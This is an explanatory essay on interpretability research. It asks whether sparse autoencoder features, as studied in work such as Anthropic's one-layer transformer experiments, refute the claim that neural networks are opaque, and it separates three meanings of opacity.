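# Do sparse autoencoder features refute the claim that neural networks are opaque?

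## The claim that single neurons cannot be read, and what would refute it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers choose the layout of the layers, and a training procedure sets the numbers inside them, called weights. A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight, but looking them up does not explain why the network labeled a photograph as an ostrich or ended a sentence in a particular way, which is why people commonly call neural networks opaque, or black boxes.

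Interpretability research tries to explain neural networks by examining their internals. For about a decade, much of it focused on single neurons, the smallest working parts of a network, and researchers kept finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things. More recently, many researchers have turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal numbers as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned list. They call these entries features, and they have extracted millions of them, many of them readable, from models as large as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Whether these features refute the claim that neural networks are opaque depends on what "opaque" means, and writers have used the word for at least three different things.

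### Neurons, activations and directions

A neuron (many papers write "unit") multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so the neuron is active on some inputs and outputs zero on others. The neuron's output is called its activation on that input. "Activation" also refers to the list of these numbers for a whole layer, so the activation of a layer with 256 neurons is a vector of 256 numbers, or a point in a 256-dimensional space. In convolutional networks, the usual kind for images until recently, one neuron is applied at every position in the image and produces a grid of numbers, which researchers generally treat as the output of a single neuron.

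Let φ(x) be the activation vector of a layer on input x. The value of neuron i is φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the vector with a one in place i and zeros everywhere else. An analyst can also choose another vector v and read φ(x)·v, a weighted sum of the layer's neurons. Each v gives a direction in activation space, and single neurons are the directions along the axes. A concept (a property that a person can name, such as "Arabic script") might line up with one axis, or it might lie along a direction between many axes. In the second case, an analyst who inspects neurons one at a time will find fragments of the concept in many of them, mixed with fragments of other concepts.

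Transformers, the current kind of language model, keep a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (or feed-forward) block, which works on one token at a time. The MLP block computes its neurons' activations from the residual stream and adds a weighted sum of them to the stream. OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, for example, has 48 layers with 6,400 MLP neurons in each. The coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons. No non-linear function acts on them one by one, so there is less reason to expect any single coordinate to represent a concept.

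### Neurons against random directions

In the early 2010s, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did this for single neurons and for random directions in the space of a layer's activations, using images that the network had not seen in training. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. With AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, the top images again looked coherent for both neurons and random directions. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning in a network's upper layers lies in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

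The researchers found that the images that most strongly activated single neurons looked meaningful, but so did the top images for random directions. This counts against the special status of neurons and also, it seems, against the method, because inspecting the top few images is a weak test if a random direction can pass it. The researchers judged only a handful of rows by eye, with no independent raters and no score. They also conceded that the top images don't explain the network's behaviour on other inputs.

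*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues at MIT, scored neurons numerically instead of relying on visual inspection. The group assembled images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes, most of them down to the pixel, and tested how well each neuron marked out each of 1,197 concepts. For each neuron, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They then measured the overlap between the region above the threshold and the region labelled with the concept, and divided it by the total area the two regions covered. A neuron that scored above 0.04 for some concept counted as a detector of it.

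They then took the 256 neurons in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet that classifies scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaces the 256 axes with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated layer supports the same classifications as the original. This is evidence that concepts align with the axes more than with random directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, reports the same result for both networks tested.

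The MIT result is better evidence because it rests on measurements over many labelled images, whereas Szegedy and colleagues relied on their impression of a few. But it supports a narrower conclusion than "neurons are readable". The threshold score of 0.04 is lenient. More importantly, when a neuron passed the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-ranked one, so they would count a neuron that responded to both cats and cars as a detector of only one of them. Their method can show that a neuron carries a concept better than a random direction does, but not that it carries only that concept.

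### Readable neurons and important neurons

The most famous readable neuron comes from a language model that predates the transformers discussed here. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they fitted a simple classifier to the network's activations, they found that one unit tracked sentiment almost by itself. A threshold on that unit sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096. When they held the unit at a fixed value while the network generated text, the reviews came out positive or negative to match, although some of the negative ones contained positive sentences.

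This is strong evidence about one unit, because it covers both what the unit responds to and what it does. But that is one unit of 4,096, and the network was trained only on product reviews, where the writer's satisfaction is probably the most useful single thing to track.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons of this selective sort matter more to a network than the others. For each neuron they computed

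selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class of images that excites it most and μ_rest its average on all the other classes. The value runs from 0, for a neuron that treats all classes alike, to 1, for a neuron that is active on a single class. They then deleted neurons, by holding their activation at zero, and recorded how much worse the network became. If selective neurons carried the main load, their deletion should have done the most damage. In a small network for MNIST digits the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, which is close to nothing. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it was −0.428, so that selective neurons mattered less, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network for the large ImageNet collection, deleting highly selective neurons did no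 more harm than deleting others.

Morcos and colleagues concluded that methods which study highly selective neurons may mislead. That seems right, but they measured selectivity for classes, which a readable neuron need not have. A neuron that detects wheels would be active for cars, buses and bicycles alike, and would score low. They acknowledged that they had tested selectivity only for classes. Deleting neurons can also understate their importance. Leavitt and Morcos observed in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that several neurons may carry the same information, in which case deleting one will have little effect. They therefore penalised class selectivity during training and, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) recounts, found that networks do not need it. These findings weaken the case for studying a network through its most striking neurons, but leave open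 whether the ordinary ones are readable.

### Neurons that respond to several things

Reports of mixed neurons go back at least to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016), which contains synthetic images that strongly excite neurons in the upper layers of an image classifier. For one neuron, the procedure repeatedly produced the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub. A better-known example comes from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described a neuron in Google's image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to some shared property, such as a pair of round shapes side by side, they generated images to excite it. The images showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things. They called such neurons polysemantic.

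Polysemantic neurons are a serious obstacle to tracing a network's computation. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They guessed that polysemantic neurons arise from superposition, in which a network spreads a concept over many neurons so that it can represent more concepts than it has neurons.

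*Zoom In* mainly argues that neurons are usually understandable, though later writers have often cited it only for the cat-and-car neuron. Its longest example is a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Olah and colleagues offered seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves, including a version of the detector for which they set all the weights by hand, based on their understanding of it. After what they described as thousands of hours of study, they held that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, has a fairly simple explanation. They presented polysemantic neurons as a problem, but the essay is optimistic overall.

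Language models gave less ground for optimism. Geva and colleagues had found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the Alignment Forum. The largest survey came three years later, when Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. The procedure had three steps:

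1. GPT-4 received passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and wrote a phrase to describe what the neuron responds to.
2. A second copy of GPT-4 received only the phrase and a passage of text, and guessed the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compared the guesses with the true activations. The score was essentially the correlation between the two, so that 1 would mean a perfect explanation and 0 a useless one.

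OpenAI reported in its announcement of the same title that more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The company described the vast majority of the explanations as poor and most of the well-explained neurons as not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes on this work, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer and report that scores fell steeply when the model under study was larger.

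A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because it stands for a single concept that people have no word for, or because GPT-4 explained it badly (human explanations scored better). An experiment by Bills and colleagues helps to separate these causes. In the same layer, they started from random directions and adjusted each one step by step to raise the score of its explanation. The final directions averaged 0.718. So GPT-4 could explain something in that layer, and the neurons were at least part of the difficulty. The comparison is biased in favor of the directions, however, because the researchers optimized them for the same score used to compare them with neurons.

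Even the few high scores look doubtful. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 neurons that scored 0.8 or more. They generated new sentences that fit each explanation, and separately looked for text that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their explanations, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fit the explanations. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

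The reason lies in how Bills and colleagues computed the score. They used ten passages for each neuron, five with its strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". Unless "2001" happens to turn up in one of the random passages, the wrong explanation gets full marks. Huang and colleagues also tested for causal effects. They gave the model a prompt about the year after a given year, replaced the activation of a supposed "years" neuron with its value from a prompt about another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match. Across their tasks they found no evidence that the neurons played the role that the explanations assigned to them. (The point about redundancy applies here as well: a swap of one neuron may fail because others carry the same information.)

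By the end of 2023, the evidence supported a weaker claim than "single neurons cannot be read". Some neurons clearly can be read, including perhaps most of those in image classifiers, at least roughly. In language models, the best automatic method available had not produced good short explanations for the great majority of neurons, and the apparent exceptions were less clean than one would expect from their scores.

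### Three claims under one word

Outside this line of research, the best-known writing on opacity is hardly about neurons. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers call models interpretable or uninterpretable without defining the term, and he questioned the common assertion that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind at once and work through every step to a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third kind concerns the training algorithm. He argued that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, may be less simulatable than a compact neural network.

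In an article of the same year on how machine-learning systems become opaque, Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, the public's lack of technical training, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning itself. The third would remain even if every company published its code and every citizen could program. Her example was a network that recognises handwritten digits, whose internal weights do not correspond to the curves, bars and diagonals that a person would look for. She came no closer than this to discussing neurons, and she used the example to argue that statistical optimisation does not match human reasoning. That argument does not depend on what any single neuron does.

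Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) was about policy. She held that explaining a black box after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practice in medicine and criminal justice, and that people should build models that are interpretable from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A sparse autoencoder is used to explain a network after the fact, so its success would advance the practice that Rudin asked people to give up.

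Put together with the experiments, this gives three claims that need separate names.

Opacity of neurons is the claim that single neurons do not each stand for one readable concept. The cat-and-car neuron and the survey of GPT-2 XL support this claim.

Opacity of all units is the stronger claim that no set of human-readable units, whether neurons, directions or something else, can be recovered from a trained network. If it is true, a network is not decomposable in Lipton's sense, even after an analyst has chosen new parts. None of the experiments above tested this claim. Szegedy and colleagues came closest to asserting it when they wrote in their abstract that networks learn "uninterpretable solutions", but they concluded that the meaning lies in the space of activations, which gives a reason to look for it there.

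Opacity of behaviour is the claim that people could not account for what a network does even if they could read its units. It is the opposite of simulatability, and it is close to what Burrell had in mind. Lipton gives the example of a linear model with a million inputs, where each weight is easy to interpret but nobody can follow a prediction through.

Work on sparse autoencoders starts from the view that single neurons are opaque. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives polysemantic neurons as a main reason to prefer directions as the unit of study, and a sparse autoencoder finds many such directions at once. EleutherAI, a research group that builds tools for the purpose, says it decomposes activations into "a sum of sparse feature directions". If neurons were readable, there would be little need for the method. Millions of readable features therefore do not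 refute the claim that neurons are opaque, which is closer to being a premise of the method. They count against the claim that all units are opaque. Refuting the claim that a network's behaviour is opaque would also require an account of how the features work together.

### Five tests for a refutation

A single counterexample should be enough to refute the claim that no readable set of units exists, but it is hard to say what counts as one. Almost anyone can produce a list of directions with plausible labels, as the 2013 result on random directions illustrates. Such a list seems to need to meet five conditions before it refutes anything of interest.

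First, the features have to be readable by a stricter test than a glance at their top examples. A description should predict which text activates a feature, even weakly, and which text does not. Huang and colleagues showed that a neuron's explanation can score above 0.8 and still fall far short of this standard. The standard applies to other units as well as neurons, and whether a unit is readable bears directly on whether it is opaque.

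The features also have to cover what the model computes. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector only approximately, and the remainder, the reconstruction error, has no labels. Researchers can replace the original vectors with the rebuilt ones and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. If they become much worse, the readable features cover only part of what the network computes, and the opacity of all units still holds for the rest. Coverage also matters for the opacity of behaviour, because the missing part of the computation may be what decided the output.

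A more philosophical condition is that the features should not depend on the researcher's settings. The researcher chooses the dictionary size, which is the number of features available to the sparse autoencoder. If a different size gives a different list of features, it is hard to say that the features were already in the network. How much this should count is open to dispute. Maps at different scales show different things and can all be accurate, and someone who wants only a usable description may not mind having several. But the claim under attack is about units that can be recovered from a network, and recovery suggests that there is a fact about which units they are. The condition therefore bears on the claim that all units are opaque, when recovery is understood in this demanding sense.

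A feature may be readable because of structure already in the text, rather than because of anything the model learned. A unit that responds to the word "Wednesday", for example, may be readable because of the word itself. One control is to run the same procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Another is to replace the learned directions with random ones. If the results look as readable as before, readability is poor evidence about what training put into the network. These controls again bear on the claim that all units are opaque, since that claim is about trained networks. They make the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made for neurons, but with a more demanding measure than visual inspection.

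The remaining condition is usefulness, which bears most on the opacity of behaviour. If features reveal how a model works, they should help people detect harmful prompts, predict errors, and change one behaviour without affecting others. A fair test compares them with simpler tools, especially the linear probe, a basic classifier that learns from labelled examples to read one concept from the raw activations. Failing this test would not make the features any less readable. A feature can also be useful without explaining the whole network. The sentiment unit of 2017 classified film reviews almost as well as the full network did, but it left the work of the other 4,095 units unexplained.

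## A one-layer model: how a sparse autoencoder recovers features

Sparse autoencoders build on the guess by Olah and colleagues that polysemantic neurons arise from superposition. If a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts are still in the layer, and anyone who knew the right directions could read them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built networks small enough to watch this happen.

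### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose that a layer consists of only two numbers, and that the network must use them to record three concepts: whether a text contains Arabic script, a DNA sequence or HTML code. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. The network can still fit three directions into it, 120 degrees apart:

- Arabic script: a = (0.87, 0.5)
- DNA: d = (−0.87, 0.5)
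- HTML: h = (0, −1)

Each vector has length 1. The network records a text by adding the vectors of the concepts present. It reads a concept back by taking the dot product of the sum with that concept's vector (multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products) and replacing any negative result with zero.

If the text contains only Arabic script, the activation vector is a. Its dot product with itself is 1. Its dot product with either of the others is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees, and the cut-off turns this into zero. The three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is exactly right.

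If an Arabic text quotes a DNA sequence, the activation vector is a + d = (0, 1). The reading for Arabic script is 1 from its own vector minus 0.5 from the DNA vector, which gives 0.5, and the reading for DNA is also 0.5. The reading for HTML is −1, which becomes zero. The network finds the right two concepts but gives each at half its strength. It can also miss a weaker concept entirely. With Arabic script at strength 1 and DNA at 0.4, the readings are 0.8 and −0.1, so the DNA reading becomes zero. With all three concepts at full strength, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

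The scheme therefore works only if the concepts rarely appear together. If the concepts occur independently and each appears in half of all texts, more than half of the texts that contain any of them contain at least two. If each appears in only one text in a hundred, that share falls to about 1%. Researchers call a concept sparse when it is absent from most inputs.

The example also includes a polysemantic neuron, the second coordinate. Its value is 0.5 for both Arabic script and DNA, so an analyst who studied it alone would find that it responds to two unrelated things but could not tell from its value which one was present. The analyst could easily tell them apart by using both coordinates.

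In their main experiment, Elhage and colleagues let training find the arrangement. They generated artificial inputs x in which each entry stood for a concept. An entry was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze, for example, 20 such entries into 5 numbers and then restore them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the directions assigned to the concepts, b is a list of constants, and ReLU is the cut-off at zero. When the concepts were active all the time, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the researchers made the concepts sparser, it stored more than five, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When all concepts were equally important and equally sparse, the directions formed triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Without the cut-off, the network never stored extra concepts,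 because a linear network always loses more from the interference than it gains from an extra concept.

In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of about 0.31, so an active concept makes its neighbours look slightly active even with a cut-off at zero. The trained networks corrected for this by learning a small negative b, which raises the cut-off, and somewhat longer vectors to compensate.

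These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition. The researchers created the concepts themselves, so they could check where the network represented each one. Nobody can do this for a language model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. 2026 research on neurons has challenged the superposition hypothesis.

A polysemantic neuron also does not prove that a network uses superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) report that they first tried to train language models without superposition, including ones in which only one neuron was active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron is on in only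 one context, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimizes loss, so it favors the neuron with two meanings. After these attempts, the group left the model as it was and looked for readable directions after training.

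### The autoencoder step by step

The triangle example specified the three directions. An analyst of a real layer has only a large collection of activation vectors and must work out both the directions and how strongly each is active on each input. With 512 neurons and 4,096 candidate directions, there are more unknowns than measurements, so infinitely many combinations of strengths would add up to the same activation vector. The problem becomes manageable only if we require nearly all the strengths to be zero. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning, and Olshausen and Field applied it to the visual cortex long before it was used on language models.

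A sparse autoencoder is a simple way to do it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version, which they take from Bricken and colleagues, in two lines:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is the layer's activation vector, with one entry per neuron, and z is a much longer list with one entry per feature. The length of z is the dictionary size.

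1. The encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_pre, which serves as a common starting point for all inputs. It then takes the dot product of the result with each row of W_enc, one row per feature, and adds a constant from b_enc. This is the same kind of reading as in the triangle.
2. The cut-off sets negative results to zero. Since the constants in b_enc can be negative, a feature can require a fairly large dot product before it becomes active at all.
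3. The decoder multiplies each feature's strength by that feature's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds everything up, along with b_pre. The sum x̂ is the rebuilt activation vector.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

on billions of activation vectors. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, a constant that the researcher sets. A feature that becomes active has to lower the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The decoder's columns usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could dodge the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the columns long.

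The penalty makes the measured strengths somewhat too low. Suppose a feature has the correct direction and a true strength of 1. If z is its measured strength, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2 the measured strength is 0.9. The researcher wants few active features, not small strengths, but training by small adjustments cannot easily reduce a count, so the penalty applies to strengths instead.

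Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, avoided this with a rule called TopK, which Makhzani and Frey had introduced in 2013. The encoder keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The decoder is the same, and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². The researcher picks the number of active features directly instead of searching for a value of λ that produces it, and nothing pulls the strengths towards zero. Gao and colleagues found that TopK rebuilt activations better than the older form with the same number of active features. But every token gets the same k, whether it is a comma or a rare technical term.

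In both forms, some features stop activating on any input during training. Researchers call these features dead and use various methods to revive them. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, periodically pointed dead features at inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

### What the method assumes

The equations build in three assumptions about the network: that concepts are directions, that they add, and that they are sparse.

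There is a fairly good argument for the first assumption. A neuron in a later layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which is a dot product, so a concept stored as a direction is available to it in one step. Older evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", which supports the second assumption too. But Bricken and colleagues allow that a network might represent some concepts along a surface of several dimensions rather than as single directions, in which case there may be no unique finite list of features to find.

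The assumption of sparsity causes a subtler problem. In the earlier example of Arabic text with a DNA sequence, the activation vector is (0, 1). Two features, one for each concept, can rebuild it at strength 1 each, so the total strength penalized is 2. If the dictionary has a spare entry, a single feature that points along (0, 1) can rebuild the same vector with a total strength of 1. The penalty therefore favors having a separate feature for the combination, whether or not the network treats the combination as a unit.

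This may be more than a curiosity. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. They considered whether the penalty was responsible. They thought it likely that the model itself had at least some such units, because a unit for "the" in a physics text can predict nouns from physics more sharply than separate units for "the" and for physics could. Both explanations seem plausible, and the sparsity of the result cannot decide between them. (Features also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows, an effect the group first saw in this model.)

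A low loss would not confirm the assumptions either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation vector perfectly by having a feature for each possible vector, but it would reveal no structure. Evidence for the assumptions has to come from what activates the features and how they affect the model's output.

### Neurons and features from one layer

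Bricken and colleagues looked for that evidence in about the simplest language model that has MLP neurons, a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of 512 neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Its neurons have the usual problem of responding to unrelated kinds of text. For example, one responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

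They recorded the neurons' activations on 8 billion tokens and trained autoencoders with dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072. Most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096 features, eight for every neuron.

To compare features with neurons, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, scored a sample of both without being told which was which. He first formed an interpretation from the text that activated the unit and from the tokens that the unit made more likely. Then he gave points as follows:

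| What he rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| Fit with the tokens that activate the unit | 0–5 |
| Fit with the tokens that the unit makes more likely | 0–3 |
| Clear gap in size between effects that fit and effects that don't, where some don't | 0–1 |
| Specificity of the interpretation | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, because the point in the fourth row does not apply to a unit whose effects all fit. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, and Jermyn scored each part of the range separately, for a total of 412 parts from 162 features and neurons. Sampling the whole range guards against a weakness in the older method of looking only at the images that activate a unit most strongly, which could make even a random direction look meaningful.

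The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis about it. Parts of a feature's range had a median score of 12. The researchers considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, but acknowledged that this was very subjective.

It would take a lot of bias to produce a gap that large. But the only rater was an author of the paper, and he may often have been able to guess whether he was looking at a feature or a neuron, since features are active on far fewer tokens. The group also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features before the analysis, 168 because they were dead and 292 because they were active on less than one token in a million and behaved oddly in other ways. "The typical feature" here means a typical one among the remaining 89%.

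Features also scored higher than neurons in an automated test, but by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each unit, then judged from the description alone whether the unit should make a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. Claude also predicted activations better for features than for neurons.

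### The Arabic script feature

The researchers tested a few features much more strictly. One responds to text in Arabic script, which is easy to check because a program can recognise the characters by their codes.

The first test was whether the feature is active only on Arabic script. About 0.13% of the tokens in the data are in Arabic script, but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature are. That share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Huang and colleagues tested well-scored neurons in GPT-2 XL and found that only half of the activating strings fit the description. The comparison somewhat favors the feature, because it was chosen deliberately, while Huang and colleagues sampled their neurons at random.

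The next test showed that the feature is not active on all Arabic script. In the random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, five times, and each time another feature specific to Arabic script was active instead. Across 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score for Arabic script.

They then tested how the feature affects the model's output. When they subtracted its contribution from the neurons' activations, the model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. The only tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts share. They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. They report that, for features in general, text produced this way matches the feature's interpretation. This evidence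 is particularly valuable because the autoencoder learns from activations alone, without access to the model's output. A feature that only reflected patterns in the text would not be expected to change predictions in ways that match its interpretation.

They also had to rule out that the autoencoder had just picked out a neuron that already responded specifically to Arabic script. They searched the top 20 examples of every neuron for Arabic script and found only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The neuron whose activation follows the feature's most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English, with Arabic as a small part. Superposition would predict such a mixture, because a text is rarely in two of these languages at once.

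Finally, they trained a second model from a different random starting point and gave it its own autoencoder. One of the new autoencoder's features had an activation that correlated at 0.91 with that of the original feature. Across all features, the median correlation with the best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

Bricken and colleagues say they chose their examples because they were easy to test. A feature for DNA sequences did about as well, with a correlation of 0.8 between its activation and a program that looks for long runs of A, T, C and G. Most of the disagreements were DNA that the program had missed, for example because of a space. For Hebrew script the correlation was 0.55. For base64, a way to write computer data as letters and digits, it was only 0.38, which they attribute mostly to the program's definition being too broad. They may well be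 right, but such a test is hard to fail, because the researcher can always revise the definition when it disagrees with the feature. For a feature such as one for fantasy games, nobody has a program to check against.

### Why the result answers the claim about neurons

A feature's activation in this experiment is a weighted sum of the 512 neurons' outputs, plus a constant, with a cut-off. The autoencoder receives only these outputs, not the text or any labels. The information that the feature uses to distinguish Arabic script from Korean must therefore already be present in the neurons' combined outputs, even though Jermyn could not interpret most of the neurons individually.

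This makes it a clearer answer than earlier results. When Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not explain most neurons in GPT-2 XL, the layers might have contained nothing a person could name. Here the same rater scored two descriptions of the same layer on the same scale, and found one mostly unreadable and the other mostly readable. The neurons' median score of 0 is some of the best evidence that neurons are opaque, but it does not support the claim that all units are opaque, at least for this layer.

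One could object that the readability comes from the autoencoder rather than the model. By simple arithmetic, the autoencoder has about 32 times as many weights as the MLP block it describes, and it learned them from 8 billion examples, so it might compute concepts that the model never uses. Bricken and colleagues shared this worry, which was one reason they chose an autoencoder over more powerful methods of dictionary learning. The autoencoder computes each feature with a single weighted sum and a cut-off, which is roughly what a neuron in a further layer could compute. The features' effects on the model's output are a stronger reply, since the direction for Arabic script does change the predictions for Arabic script. I find the objection hard to sustain for the few features that the researchers examined this closely, but the evidence is thinner for the thousands of others.

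Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model and also found that the features spread over many neurons. 92% of the feature directions involved more than ten neurons, and only 4% came close to a single neuron. A significant fraction of his features were readable, but more than half were almost never active, and nearly all of these shared the same encoder direction, which he could not interpret.

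The readable features also miss some of what the MLP block does. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with ones rebuilt from the features, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP block provides. With their largest dictionary, it kept 94.5%. They warn that these percentages probably overstate how well the features do, because the baseline is a model with its MLP block switched off entirely, and a much smaller MLP block could also recover a large share of the improvement.

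### The parallel result in deeper models

A separate group reached similar conclusions at almost the same time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small language models with several layers. They used the same loss, but made the encoder's weight matrix the transpose of the decoder's, so that the same direction both detects a feature and rebuilds it. The ICLR version of the paper has the same title but lists Huben first (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024).

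They scored the features with the method of Bills and colleagues and compared them with four alternatives: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis and by independent component analysis. The sparse features scored clearly higher in the early layers, but their advantage shrank in later layers and was almost gone in the final one. The later features may be worse, or they may be harder to describe from the input text alone because their main role is to affect the output.

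The sparse features scored higher than the alternatives, but their scores were not necessarily high. The first five features in one dictionary, not chosen for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The scoring method also favours strong activations, as Huang and colleagues later showed for neurons. When Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison using only random passages, all the scores fell, but the sparse features still scored higher than the alternatives.

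They also tested how the features affect the model's predictions. They gave Pythia-410M a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, and a second version with Vanessa in Bob's place. Then they copied the strengths of selected features from the second version into the first and measured how far the predictions moved towards Vanessa. They needed to change fewer sparse features than principal components to get the same shift. This suggests the features divide the computation in a useful way, at least for this task.

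Cunningham and colleagues' result bears less directly on the claim about neurons than Anthropic's, because it mainly concerns the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons. When they applied the method to MLP neurons, many features were easier to read than the neurons, but so many others were dead that sometimes fewer features than neurons remained in use. Replacing the residual stream at one layer of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction also made the model's predictions worse, raising perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens) from 25 to 40.

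### The limits of a one-layer model

In a one-layer model, only a very nearly linear step separates the MLP block from the output. The researchers could therefore multiply a feature's direction by the remaining weights to see which tokens it makes more likely. In a deep model, later layers transform the feature many times, and its effect may depend on what else is active. Bricken and colleagues note that the simple route to the output also makes the model more likely to represent concepts as directions, which makes their results less likely to carry over to deeper models. The experiments on Pythia ease this concern somewhat.

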